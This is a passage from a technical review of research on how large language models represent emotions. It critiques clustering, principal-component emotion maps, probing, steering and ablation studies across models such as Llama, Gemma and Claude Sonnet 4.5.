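*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for a hierarchy, based on models' outputs rather than their hidden states. It treats "joy" as the parent of "optimism" if a model gives "joy" a high probability whenever "optimism" is likely, but not the other way round. Larger Llama models produced deeper trees. When Llama 405B had to choose among 135 emotion words, it chose the exact word 15.2% of the time but identified the correct broad group, out of six, 87.1% of the time.

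A model that could distinguish only the six groups and guessed a word within them would choose the correct word about 4% of the time. Llama 405B therefore distinguishes emotions within the groups, though not reliably. This result is consistent with many arrangements of its hidden states, and Llama 405B is far larger than any model Iyer and colleagues tested.

### The effect of prompt, pooling and method

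Before comparing models, Iyer and colleagues tried several ways of getting one vector per comment from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. These are the best AMI scores with the 28 labels at any layer:

| Input and pooling | AMI |
|---|---|
| Comment alone | 0.106 |
| Prompt asking for the emotion, final position | 0.171 |
| Same prompt, average over the comment's tokens | 0.045 |
| Same prompt, average over all tokens | 0.042 |

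Changing the pooling alone cuts the score to about a quarter. For the four sentiment labels the drop is even larger, from 0.129 to 0.010 or less. So the claim that this model groups texts by emotion could be roughly true or almost false, depending on the pooling.

Iyer and colleagues used the emotion prompt and the final position for all seven models because this combination matched the labels best, so the low AMI scores do not come from a poor choice among the options they tried. But the choice also limits what the two-cluster result means, because the model is about to name an emotion at the final position and may group comments by the answers it will give. Comparing the clusters with the model's answers, as well as with the human labels, would test this. The valence split may be much weaker when the same model reads a comment for another purpose.

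The family effect depends on the clustering method too. It persisted when Iyer and colleagues changed the layer, the number of clusters or the random start of k-means. It was less consistent with average linkage, which repeatedly joins the two groups with the smallest average distance. Depending on the model, same-family labels shared clusters more often in 35% to 93% of the settings, and the difference was significant in 10% to 80%.

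They also switched from Euclidean to cosine distance, but that is probably not the main cause if they kept the vectors at length 1. A third change, using at most 100 comments per label for average linkage, may matter more because it removed most of the imbalance between common and rare emotions. Running k-means on the same smaller sample would separate the effect of the method from that of the sample.

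### Noisy and uneven labels

A poor match between clusters and labels can also come from the labels, because a comment can have a single label even when raters disagreed about it. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, cites the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five raters gave five different answers, among them gratitude, admiration, and excitement with joy. Only "approval" appeared in two of the answers, so it became the comment's one official label.

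The Next Web (2022) reported on an audit by Surge AI, whose workers found strong labelling errors in 308 of 1,000 GoEmotions comments. For example, the dataset labels "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. Surge AI sells data labelling, so it had an interest in finding errors, but many of its examples are hard to dispute.

If a model separated 28 equally common emotions perfectly and 30% of the labels were wrong at random, the AMI would still be about 0.52, far above 0.171 to 0.213. Random label errors at the rate in the audit are therefore not enough to explain the weak match. Label errors also can't explain why the silhouette is highest at two clusters, because neither k-means nor the silhouette uses the labels.

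Systematic disagreement is a bigger problem for the close pairs. Demszky and colleagues told raters that fear means "Being afraid or worried" and that nervousness means "Apprehension, worry, anxiety", so a worried comment fits both. Agreement between two raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.394 for fear, 0.144 for nervousness and 0.095 for grief. If raters split worried comments between the two labels more or less arbitrarily, fear and nervousness will share clusters no matter how well the model understands the comments.

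The labels are very unbalanced, with 12,823 neutral comments and 39 for grief. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a speech recognition paper, explains that K-means tends to make clusters of similar size and that the centres of small groups drift into large ones. If the 28 clusters were equal in size, each would hold about 1,300 comments. Neutral comments would fill about ten clusters, and all the grief comments would make up 3% of one.

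This makes the results for grief and other rare labels unreliable, but it probably doesn't explain the low overall AMI. If k-means split the neutral comments into ten equal clusters and clustered the other comments correctly, the AMI would be about 0.87. The four rarest labels cover less than 1% of the comments, so missing them entirely would hardly lower the AMI.

"Neutral" is also an odd category to look for in a model. Raters chose it whenever they weren't sure of an emotion, so it includes comments with mild or ambiguous feelings as well as those with none. The most useful check on the two-cluster result would be to repeat the full analysis without neutral comments or with equal numbers of comments for each label, which Iyer and colleagues did not do.

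### Does "overcompression" fault the model?

Iyer and colleagues call the overall pattern "overcompression", meaning that broad distinctions organise the hidden states more strongly than many of the fine ones in GoEmotions. They note that this is relative to the GoEmotions labels, but the word still suggests that a model has lost information it should have kept. The probe scores show that much of that information is still there, and the clusters show only that fine distinctions account for less of the distance between comments than broad ones do.

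People's judgments have a similar structure. Demszky and colleagues clustered the emotion labels by how raters had used them. Emotions that differ mainly in intensity, such as annoyance and anger, were close together, and the largest clusters closely matched positive and negative sentiment. A model that places fear near nervousness and both far from joy roughly matches the raters' judgments.

The fine labels are not arbitrary, however. Demszky and colleagues also found 27 statistically significant dimensions in the ratings, as many as there are emotions, so raters as a group do make finer distinctions. A model whose hidden states encoded none of these distinctions would be missing real information about emotion.

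The boundaries between labels also vary across datasets. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained classifiers on three datasets and compared them on the same 2,765 texts. The classifier trained on GoEmotions marked 7.6% of the texts as fearful and another marked 70.8%, yet the two ranked the texts by fearfulness in largely the same order. Much of the gap between the percentages came from how common the fear label was in each dataset, and adding GoEmotions' nervousness category to fear did not close it. A model's failure to reproduce one dataset's boundary is therefore weak evidence of a defect in the model.

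It would be fairer to compare the model with how people relate the emotions in the same comments. If raters often choose both fear and nervousness for the same comment, a model should place the two close together, and it overcompresses them only if it places them closer than the raters do. Iyer and colleagues could not make this comparison because they kept only the final labels, but Demszky and colleagues released every rater's choices, which makes it possible.

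## How emotions are arranged relative to one another

Many studies of "emotion geometry" examine how emotions relate to one another, such as whether a model places fear closer to nervousness than to joy. They average the hidden states of all the texts for each emotion, subtract the overall average and compare the resulting emotion vectors. These vectors can form a clear map even if emotion has very little influence on where individual texts lie, so a clear map does not show that emotion organises the representation space.

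### What averaging removes

Take a collection with the same number of stories for every combination of emotion and topic. We can split the hidden state of story $j$ about emotion $e$ and topic $t$ into four parts:

$$h_{etj}=\mu+a_e+b_t+r_{etj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the stories, $a_e$ is what the emotion adds, $b_t$ is what the topic adds, and $r$ is everything else, including length and wording. The emotion terms average to zero over the emotions, and the topic terms average to zero over the topics. Now average all the stories about one emotion. Every emotion has the same topics, so the topic terms cancel and leave $\mu+a_e+\bar r_e$. Subtracting the average over all emotions gives the emotion vector:

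$$v_e=a_e+(\bar r_e-\bar r)$$

Topic has disappeared entirely. The remainder's variance in an average of $n$ stories is $1/n$ of its variance in a single story, so it shrinks as the collection grows. Length and wording therefore average out too, except where they differ between emotions on average. If grief stories were usually longer than joy stories, that difference would be part of $a_e$.

Vocabulary differs between emotions. Hollowell built emotion vectors from word counts alone, using stories on 50 topics, and compared them with vectors from stories on 50 other topics. For 88% of the 171 emotions, the nearest vector in the other set belonged to the same emotion.

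In the 1,000-dimensional example, emotion accounts for 0.8% of the variance among stories and the keywords for 9%. If we average 1,200 stories for each emotion, half of them with emotion words, the keywords contribute nothing to the variance between the averages, and emotion accounts for about 96% of it.

Researchers usually then find the principal components of the emotion vectors and report the first component's share of the variance between emotions. To convert this to a share of the variance among texts, we multiply it by $R$, the share of the variance among texts that emotion accounts for. Bollepally and colleagues' figure for $R$ in a small Llama model was at most about 8%. If the first component held 27% of the variance between emotions in such a space, the differences between emotions along it would account for only about 2% of the variance among texts.

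We can't determine $R$ from the emotion vectors. If we double every $a_e$, the angles between the vectors stay the same, and so does the first component's share, apart from the effect of noise. But $R$ rises, because emotion now moves each text twice as far.

### A map of 171 emotions

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, from Anthropic, is the largest study of this kind. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, spread evenly over 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For most analyses they used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

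They also removed the main directions of variation in neutral text, a step Hollowell copied. This makes the vectors cleaner, but it also discards some of the features other than emotion that distinguish texts from one another.

Similar emotions had similar vectors, and k-means with ten clusters grouped them into recognisable families, such as sadness, grief and melancholy, or anger, hostility and frustration. Joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. Subtracting the average across emotions places the origin in the middle of the emotion vectors, so some of them must lie on opposite sides of it. The negative similarity therefore doesn't show that the model's representations of joyful and sad texts point in opposite directions.

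The first component explained about 27% of the variance between emotions, and the second about 14%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with rated pleasantness, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with rated arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these results a "sanity check" on the vectors and expect that a simple model of word meanings would give a similar map. They are mainly interested in what happens when they add the vectors to the model's hidden states, which tests whether the model uses the information.

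*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, with new stories from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two components explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance and correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 and 0.67. The ten families were less stable. Runs of k-means from 50 random starts agreed with one another at an average ARI of 0.686, and with Anthropic's published families at 0.660. Gemma's families therefore match Claude's almost as well as they match one another across runs, but the exact boundaries between families mean little in either model.

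Hollowell's test with starting word vectors supports the expectation about word meanings. The table of similarities between emotions computed from these vectors was already close to the table from the main layer, with a cosine of 0.882 between them. The starting vectors reflect pleasantness much better than arousal, so the model's layers contribute most to representing arousal. Much of the rest of the map is present in the stories' vocabulary before the model processes it.

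### Larger models and other families

Hollowell then applied the same procedure to six versions of Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters:

| Version | First component's share, 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.6% | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | 31.9% | 29.2% | 27.3% |

The first component's correlation with pleasantness was 0.71 to 0.78 in all six models. Its share fell as model size increased, although Hollowell had predicted a rise. This means that pleasantness accounts for less of the difference between emotions in the larger models, not that emotion matters less overall. When Hollowell assigned new stories to the emotion with the nearest average, accuracy was about the same at every model size.

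The five-point fall may not be due to size alone. Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27B model from scratch. The first component's share also varies by much more than five points between layers. In the base 27B model, it is 43% at layer 10, about 27% between layers 27 and 34, and about 42% at the last layer. Comparing the models at two thirds of their depth is reasonable, but the share may rise and fall at different relative depths in each model.

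Jeong compared models from different developers, using short passages that describe 21 emotional states, including "neutral". For the instruction-tuned models in five families (Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Mistral and two generations of Llama), the rank correlations between the models' dissimilarity matrices ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. The two Llama generations had the highest correlation. The sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, was the exception, and its representations were anisotropic.

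Jeong's description of the five geometries as "nearly identical" is too strong for the lower end of the range. At a correlation of 0.74, one model's ranking of the pairs accounts for only about 55% of the variance in the other's. The agreement is still substantial, but every model read the same passages, so some of it may come from vocabulary shared by passages about related emotions. Hollowell's word-count result makes this a serious possibility.

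Jeong's rule for choosing layers is also questionable. For each model, Jeong used the layer with the lowest average cosine between the 21 emotion vectors, assuming that the emotions are furthest apart there. But centring makes the vectors sum to zero, and if they also have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/20 however they are arranged. The average can differ between layers only because the lengths are unequal, so it is a poor guide to how well a layer separates the emotions.

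### Probe accuracy as a distance

In their main analysis, Choi and Weber use pairwise probe accuracy, rather than averages, as the distance between emotions. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, this measure can hide large differences in how far apart emotions are. For two Gaussian clouds, the best possible accuracy is 99.4% when the gap is 5 times the noise and 99.99997% when it is 10 times the noise, so doubling the gap increases the measured distance by only 0.6 percentage points.

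Choi and Weber's test sets were too small to detect such a difference. The rarest emotion in their Gemma-2-9B analysis had 101 comments. With an equal number from another emotion and a fifth of the data held out for testing, the test set has about 40 comments, so one mistake changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

In Gemma-2-9B, accuracies approach the ceiling, so all the distances approach 1. If they were exactly equal, a two-dimensional map could only show an arbitrary arrangement of the emotions. Mistral-7B's average accuracies ranged from about 55% to 89% across layers. The ceiling is less of a problem in its later layers, but its early layers are close to the floor of 50%, where the distances again become almost equal.

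Some information about the distances between emotions does survive. Choi and Weber compared their maps with human ratings of pleasantness and arousal for 17 emotion words, using shuffled labels as a baseline. The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Probes make most of their mistakes on similar emotions, so even high accuracies can preserve part of the order of the distances. But accuracies don't preserve the proportions between distances, which matter for claims about the map's shape or number of dimensions.

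Choi and Weber's check with cosine distances has no such ceiling. But both analyses use only the comments that the model labelled correctly, which for Gemma is about 19% of all comments. Choi and Weber found that misclassified comments lie closer to the boundary between the two emotions involved, so leaving them out makes the emotions look more separate than they are in the full collection.

### Why studies disagree about arousal

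The link between the first component and pleasantness is the most consistent result in this literature. Results for arousal vary far more. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two small instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on the same 171 emotions. They had each model write a set of stories and ran both sets through both models. The table gives each model's highest correlation at any layer for their study, and correlations at about two thirds of the depth for the others:

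| Study | Stories per emotion | First component and pleasantness | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell, six Gemma 2 models | 1,200 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues, stories by Gemma | 9 | 0.76 and 0.83 | 0.45 and 0.41 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues, stories by Apertus | 9 | 0.72 and 0.79 | 0.17 and 0.21 |

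The source of the stories clearly matters for arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain more physical signs of arousal and vary more in intensity, but have not checked this. Nine stories per emotion is also a very small sample. In the 1,000-dimensional example without keywords, emotion would account for about 14% of the variance between averages of nine stories, and noise for the rest.

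Part of the disagreement comes from the habit of looking for arousal on the second component. In Hollowell's replication, the second and third components explained 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. When two components are this close, their directions are poorly determined. If the shares were equal, any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would fit equally well. A small change in the texts, the layer or the list of emotions can rotate the axes and shift arousal from one component to the other, even if the emotions have barely moved relative to one another.

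Hollowell's layer-by-layer results fit this account. The second component's correlation with arousal went from −0.41 at layer 26 to 0.67 at layer 31. But the second and third components together predicted arousal with a correlation of 0.71 at layer 26 and 0.75 at layer 31, so the plane they span already contained much of the information at layer 26. Refitting the components on only the 45 rated emotions also moved arousal off the second component. Hollowell therefore declined to count the arousal axis as replicated, despite a correlation almost equal to Anthropic's. The second component's instability justifies that decision, but it is not a good reason to doubt that the model represents arousal.

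In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) also found arousal spread over several components. They used Reddit comments from GoEmotions and subtracted the average for neutral comments from each emotion's average. Centring the vectors to find the components cancels the neutral average, so this is equivalent to subtracting the overall average. But the comments weren't matched by topic, so topics more common with one emotion than another remain in the vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component's correlation with the model's own ratings of pleasantness reached 0.89. For arousal, the best single component reached 0.54, and a weighted combination of components reached 0.87.

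Some of that last improvement could be overfitting, since there are only 27 emotions. An ordinary regression on ten meaningless components would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with 27 ratings, although Sun and colleagues used a penalty that reduces this risk. They also tested the two directions on 44,728 single words that people had rated, and found a correlation of 0.71 for pleasantness but only 0.23 for arousal. Single words are a hard test for arousal, which depends on the situation more than pleasantness does.

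Reichman and colleagues describe their second component as dominance, or control over the situation, and find something like arousal only on the fourth. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that the sentences would differ mainly in emotion, and named the components based on the order of a handful of emotions along each. With so few emotions, adding or removing one can change the order of the components. Their result is therefore compatible with the others, and the second component may not represent the same thing in different studies.

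### Depth and method

Van der Ben and colleagues also found opposite patterns across layers in Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with pleasantness in the first half of the model, then rose above 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked between layers 13 and 16 of 42 and then fell, and with the Apertus stories it was near zero by layer 18. In Hollowell's results, Gemma 2 27B is closer to Apertus than to Gemma-4-E4B, with a correlation of around 0.5 in the early layers and about 0.74 between layers 27 and 34. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, likewise report that the representation shared across datasets appears in the later layers, and that vectors from one dataset work almost as well on another.

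Gemma-4-E4B may still encode pleasantness at layer 18. The first component captures whatever varies most between the emotion vectors, so another difference may have become larger than the difference in pleasantness. Because the CKA between any two layers was at least 0.73, Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the information is preserved, but CKA can't establish this. In the 1,000-dimensional example, it stayed at 0.996 after we removed the difference between grief and rage entirely. Predicting pleasantness from several components at layer 18 would be a better test.

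The largest disagreement is between extraction methods. Jeong compared vectors from a model reading ready-made passages with vectors from the same model writing emotional stories. The two dissimilarity matrices correlated at only 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B. This may mean that models represent emotion differently when they read than when they write.

But the writing method may be too unreliable to support that interpretation. Jeong ran it twice, changing only the numerical precision, and agreement between the two runs was only 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama. Jeong attributes this to precision, but the small number of stories could matter as much. Jeong generated ten stories from each of five prompts but always took the most probable next token, which normally produces the same story each time a prompt is used. Each emotion may therefore have had only five distinct stories,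 and a rounding difference early in a story can change the rest of it.

If we take the agreement between the two runs as the writing method's reliability, even a perfect reading method could correlate with it only up to the square root of that reliability, or about 0.46 in Mistral and 0.73 in Llama. The observed correlations are still lower, so reading and writing may well differ, but by less than the raw correlations imply. Jeong also found that changing eight details of the writing method together, including the layer and the number of stories, reduced agreement to between 0.02 and 0.03. Differences in method alone can therefore make vectors from two studies disagree.

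### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Jeong and Keeman seem to disagree about instruction tuning. Jeong concludes that tuning barely changes a mature emotion geometry. Across five model families, the dissimilarity matrices of the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, with 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B. Keeman concludes that tuning reorganised Llama-3-8B, where the silhouette score for emotion roughly doubled.

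Both sets of measurements can be right, because Jeong measured which emotions are similar to which, while Keeman measured how strongly emotion separates individual texts. If tuning made every difference between emotions 1.5 times as large and changed nothing else, the angles between emotion vectors would stay the same, so Jeong's correlation would be 1. But if emotion accounted for 7% of the variance among texts before tuning, that share would rise to about 15%. Keeman's silhouettes imply roughly these shares for the two versions of Llama-3-8B.

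The studies also used separate releases, Llama-3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong read the end of a plain passage at a layer less than halfway through the model, while Keeman read the point where the model was about to name an emotion. Keeman's result may also reflect the choice of layers rather than tuning. The numbers are compatible, but they don't confirm that tuning strengthened emotion in Llama-3-8B.

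In Reichman and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, whether tuning makes the representation of emotions more consistent depends on the measure. They compared emotions in human-written datasets with the same emotions in their rewritten sentences. On the English datasets, the average cosine between matching emotions was 0.84 in the base version and 0.93 in the tuned one, which suggests a more consistent representation after tuning. But a measure of distortion in the distances between texts also rose, from 0.15 to 0.22. In OLMo 2, this distortion fell after tuning.

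Hollowell and Keeman can be compared more closely on Gemma-2-9B, because both studied its base and tuned versions. Keeman's silhouette for emotion fell by more than half after tuning. Hollowell compared the two versions' similarity tables at each layer, and the correlation averaged more than 0.99 in each third of the model. The relations between emotions were therefore almost the same in both versions, even if tuning changed how much emotion influenced individual texts.

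Hollowell found small changes that were consistent across the three sizes of Gemma 2. Tuning raised the correlation between the first component and pleasantness by 0.05 to 0.06, and lowered the correlation between the second component and arousal by 0.02 to 0.14. These changes were below the threshold of 0.15 that Hollowell had set in advance. That threshold was stricter than necessary because it did not account for both versions of a model being scored on the same emotions. In a later analysis that did, the average changes were reliably different from zero.

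Some emotions also moved more than others. Hollowell aligned the two main components of each pair of base and tuned models and measured how far every emotion had shifted. "Regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the 13 most displaced of the 171 emotions at every model size, and the full rankings for the 2B and 27B models correlated at 0.81. Hollowell found no clear evidence that tuning particularly affects emotions of self-judgment, such as guilt, but could test only seven of them.

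## Whether the model uses what the tests find

Linear probes and geometric measures describe a model's hidden states, but not what the model does with them. A model might hold information about grief that never affects its next word. It might also rely heavily on information that barely affects where the hidden states for different texts lie. That possibility is a serious problem for geometric tests, because weak clustering by emotion would not then mean that emotion has little effect on the model's output.

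### Important features with little variance

The clearest evidence comes from a small network that computed two features perfectly, although one explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the other about 5%. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) designed it to isolate this effect in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. The input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The features were independent and each had its own output, so both mattered equally to the task.

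Variance grows with the square of the gap between a feature's two averages, so a ten-to-one ratio in variance means the easy feature's gap was about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as wide. The ratio of keywords to emotion in the 1,000-dimensional example is almost the same, at 20 to 6.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features by changing its hidden states. They took the difference between the average states with and without the hard feature, then added it to or subtracted it from the state for each input. This could flip every answer about the hard feature without changing any about the easy one. The same procedure worked for the easy feature but took a larger change, so the hard feature was easier to control despite having less variance.

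One of the two main causes of the imbalance is the order of learning, since features that a network learns first tend to account for more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, although the easy feature still dominated.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns in the hidden layers, which spreads out the variance connected with the feature. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. The gap remained large when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first.

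A feature present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. But simple features aren't always represented most strongly. Some image-recognition networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour more easily.

Strong features also dominate RSA. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on the easy feature, the hard feature or both. Networks trained on both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another, even though they did the same task. This strengthens the suspicion that shared vocabulary explains some of the agreement Jeong found between model families, since vocabulary is a simple feature that all the models probably represent strongly. Low agreement would not show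 that two models differ in how well they recognise emotion.

The imbalance can be even greater in a real language model. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models, averaging hidden states over each text's tokens. At the layers they chose, a single direction explained 99.7% of the variance among neutral Reddit comments in the smaller model and 99.1% in the larger. One direction can't hold everything that distinguishes thousands of comments, so most of that information must lie in the remaining variance, which is under 1% of the total.

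Keeman's finding that texts group more by source than by emotion in four of the six models is open to this objection. The sources differ in ways that are fairly simple to detect, such as length and grammatical person, whereas recognising grief in the story of the widow's kitchen means combining the untouched plate, the photo and the urn. The texts may therefore group by source because the features that distinguish sources are simple, and not because the model relies on them more. Iyer and colleagues' two clusters could have a similar explanation, since the difference between pleasant and unpleasant is relevant to far more text than the difference between fear and nervousness.

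Researchers could test for a bias towards simple features by measuring emotion's share of the variance separately in texts with and without emotion words. Emotion words make the emotion simpler to detect, so if the bias exists, emotion's share should be larger in the texts with emotion words, even if the model names the emotion equally well in both.

The objection doesn't show that language models use emotion. Lampinen and colleagues trained their network to output the hard feature, but nobody trained Llama specifically to output Keeman's eight emotions. Emotion may take up little of the space because the model rarely needs it.

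### What a new classifier picks up first

The best defence of geometric tests is still that a downstream component with limited weights can use a strong signal more easily than a faint one. Lampinen and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training new classifiers on the hidden states of networks that had already learned an easy feature and a hard one. The new label was equally related to both, so a classifier could rely on either. They tested the classifiers on inputs where only one of the features predicted the label.

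The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weak predictors, but relied much more on the easy one when both were strong predictors. Geometry can therefore help predict which of two equally useful features a new classifier will learn to use. A classifier trained on a model's hidden states might well learn length instead of emotion if all the grief stories in its training data were long and all the rage stories were short.

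This result is less informative about a model's existing layers, because they were trained together with the hidden states they read. For example, the original network's output layer read the hard feature perfectly despite its small variance.

### Decodable information with little effect

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds, either. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as Tokyo being part of Japan. For each parent category, such as Japan, they found a direction in the hidden states of its members and used it in two tests.

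Their accuracy score is the share of new examples for which the correct parent's direction matches the hidden state best. Their causality score measures whether the directions can change the model's answer. Given "Paris is part of", they subtract the direction for France from the hidden state of "Paris" and add the one for Germany. The change succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France. These are the scores for two of their four models:

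| Subject | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B, causality | Qwen3 14B, accuracy | Qwen3 14B, causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, the directions identify the parent 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B but change the model's answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues take such cases as evidence that a model can encode information without using it.

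Sakata and colleagues kept only examples that the models had answered correctly, so Qwen3 14B must have identified the parent somehow, despite its low scores. It may use other directions, or it may store the information in several places, so that changing one is not enough.

Measured causality depends heavily on how the direction is chosen. In Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.56 with Sakata and colleagues' method, which takes account of how the model turns the hidden state for "Tokyo" into the one for "Japan". It averaged 0.35 with the weights of an ordinary linear classifier, 0.16 with average hidden states and 0.001 with random directions. Emotion vectors are also built from average hidden states, so steering with one could fail even if the model does use emotion.

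Sakata and colleagues also found that what they learned from one subject often helped them decode parents in another, but usually failed when they used it to change the model's answers there. By the same reasoning, the model could rely on different directions for texts with and without emotion words, even though Keeman's probes transfer between them.

Liang and colleagues' study of technical drawings comes closer to a case of unused information. Probes on eight models identified the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, with a macro F1 of 0.68 to 0.73. When asked about the same pairs, the models scored only 0.03 to 0.34. Part of the problem was that models favoured certain labels. Mistral-7B, for example, answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. But correcting for this only raised the range to 0.14–0.38. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised their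 scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70, though it may have changed their representations as well as how they use them.

A model's predictions can also become more or less dependent on a feature while the feature's probe score stays high. Wang and colleagues followed two Pythia language models through training and measured how sensitive next-token prediction error was to small changes along a concept's directions. For parts of speech, this sensitivity peaked early and then declined, while decodability rose and levelled off. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for emotion, but a stable probe score would not be enough to show that a model's reliance on emotion was stable.

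### Steering with emotion vectors

Researchers test directly whether a model uses encoded emotion information by changing a hidden state and checking whether the output changes. Three methods are common. Steering adds a chosen vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the hidden state $h$, giving $h'=h+\alpha v$. Ablation removes the part of the hidden state that lies along chosen directions. Activation patching replaces the whole hidden state with one from another text.

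Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether emotion vectors influence Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between the two activities in every pair. They used these choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players.

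They then added an emotion vector to the hidden states for the words describing half of the activities and repeated the choices. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had previously chosen equally often between two activities, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

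Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the effect of steering with the model's unsteered behaviour. For each emotion, they correlated how strongly each activity activated the vector with the activity's score before steering. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". Across the 35 emotions they steered with, these correlations predicted the effect of steering ($r=0.85$). This is good evidence that the vectors' directions matter, because a general disturbance of the same strength would not raise some scores and lower others in the predicted order. Barenholtz's word vectors reproduce much of the decoding evidence, but they cannot explain this result, which comes from changing the model's hidden states.

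However, the 35 vectors may not have separate effects. Emotion vectors differ mainly in pleasantness, so a single pleasantness direction could account for most of the correlation. If steering with "grief" and "rage" had different effects, each consistent with its emotion, that would be better evidence that the model uses the finer distinctions.

Tak and colleagues ran a similar test in Llama 3.2 1B, using directions for appraisals instead of emotion vectors. Appraisals are judgments about a situation, such as whether the person caused it. Strengthening the direction for personal responsibility moved the model's answers from sadness towards guilt, as psychological theory predicts. Both emotions are unpleasant, so pleasantness alone is unlikely to explain the change.

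The steering by Sofroniew and colleagues was probably much stronger than the effect of an ordinary emotional text, so the changes it caused may not resemble what happens when the model reads such text. They used a strength of 0.5, which means that the added vector was half as long as a typical hidden state, and applied it across several middle layers. Bollepally and colleagues found that emotion accounted for at most 8% of the variance in a small Llama model. At 8%, emotion would typically move a text's hidden state by at most $\sqrt{0.08}\approx0.28$ of the typical length, and by less if all texts share a large offset.

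Very strong steering can break a model. When Choi and Weber pushed hidden states along an axis between joy and anger, three raters who didn't know the condition agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity, which is poor evidence of how the model normally handles anger.

Khan and colleagues used much smaller changes, between 1% and 5% of the hidden state's length, while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. They built a pleasantness direction by subtracting the average of four unpleasant emotion vectors from the average of four pleasant ones. After they removed the dominant direction in neutral text, a 5% change along the pleasantness direction multiplied the odds of "positive" over "negative" by about 1.5 in the smaller model and 3.4 in the larger. The largest effects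 among 50 random directions were factors of 1.2 and 1.8. Without that removal, the pleasantness direction had no more effect than the strongest random ones, which again suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of direction.

### Removing the emotion directions

Steering shows that a model responds to a change along a direction, while ablation tests whether the model needs the information normally encoded along it. When Khan and colleagues removed all the directions spanned by their eight emotion vectors, accuracy on tweets fell from about 87% to 78% in both models. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one percentage point.

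That comparison favours emotion, because the emotion directions held 5% to 8% of the hidden states' squared length and the random ones less than 1%. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with changes of equal size:

| Loss of accuracy on tweets, in percentage points | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing random directions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Removing emotion directions, in full | 9.33 | 9.67 |
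| Removing emotion directions, at the same size of change as the random ones | 3.17 | 1.56 |

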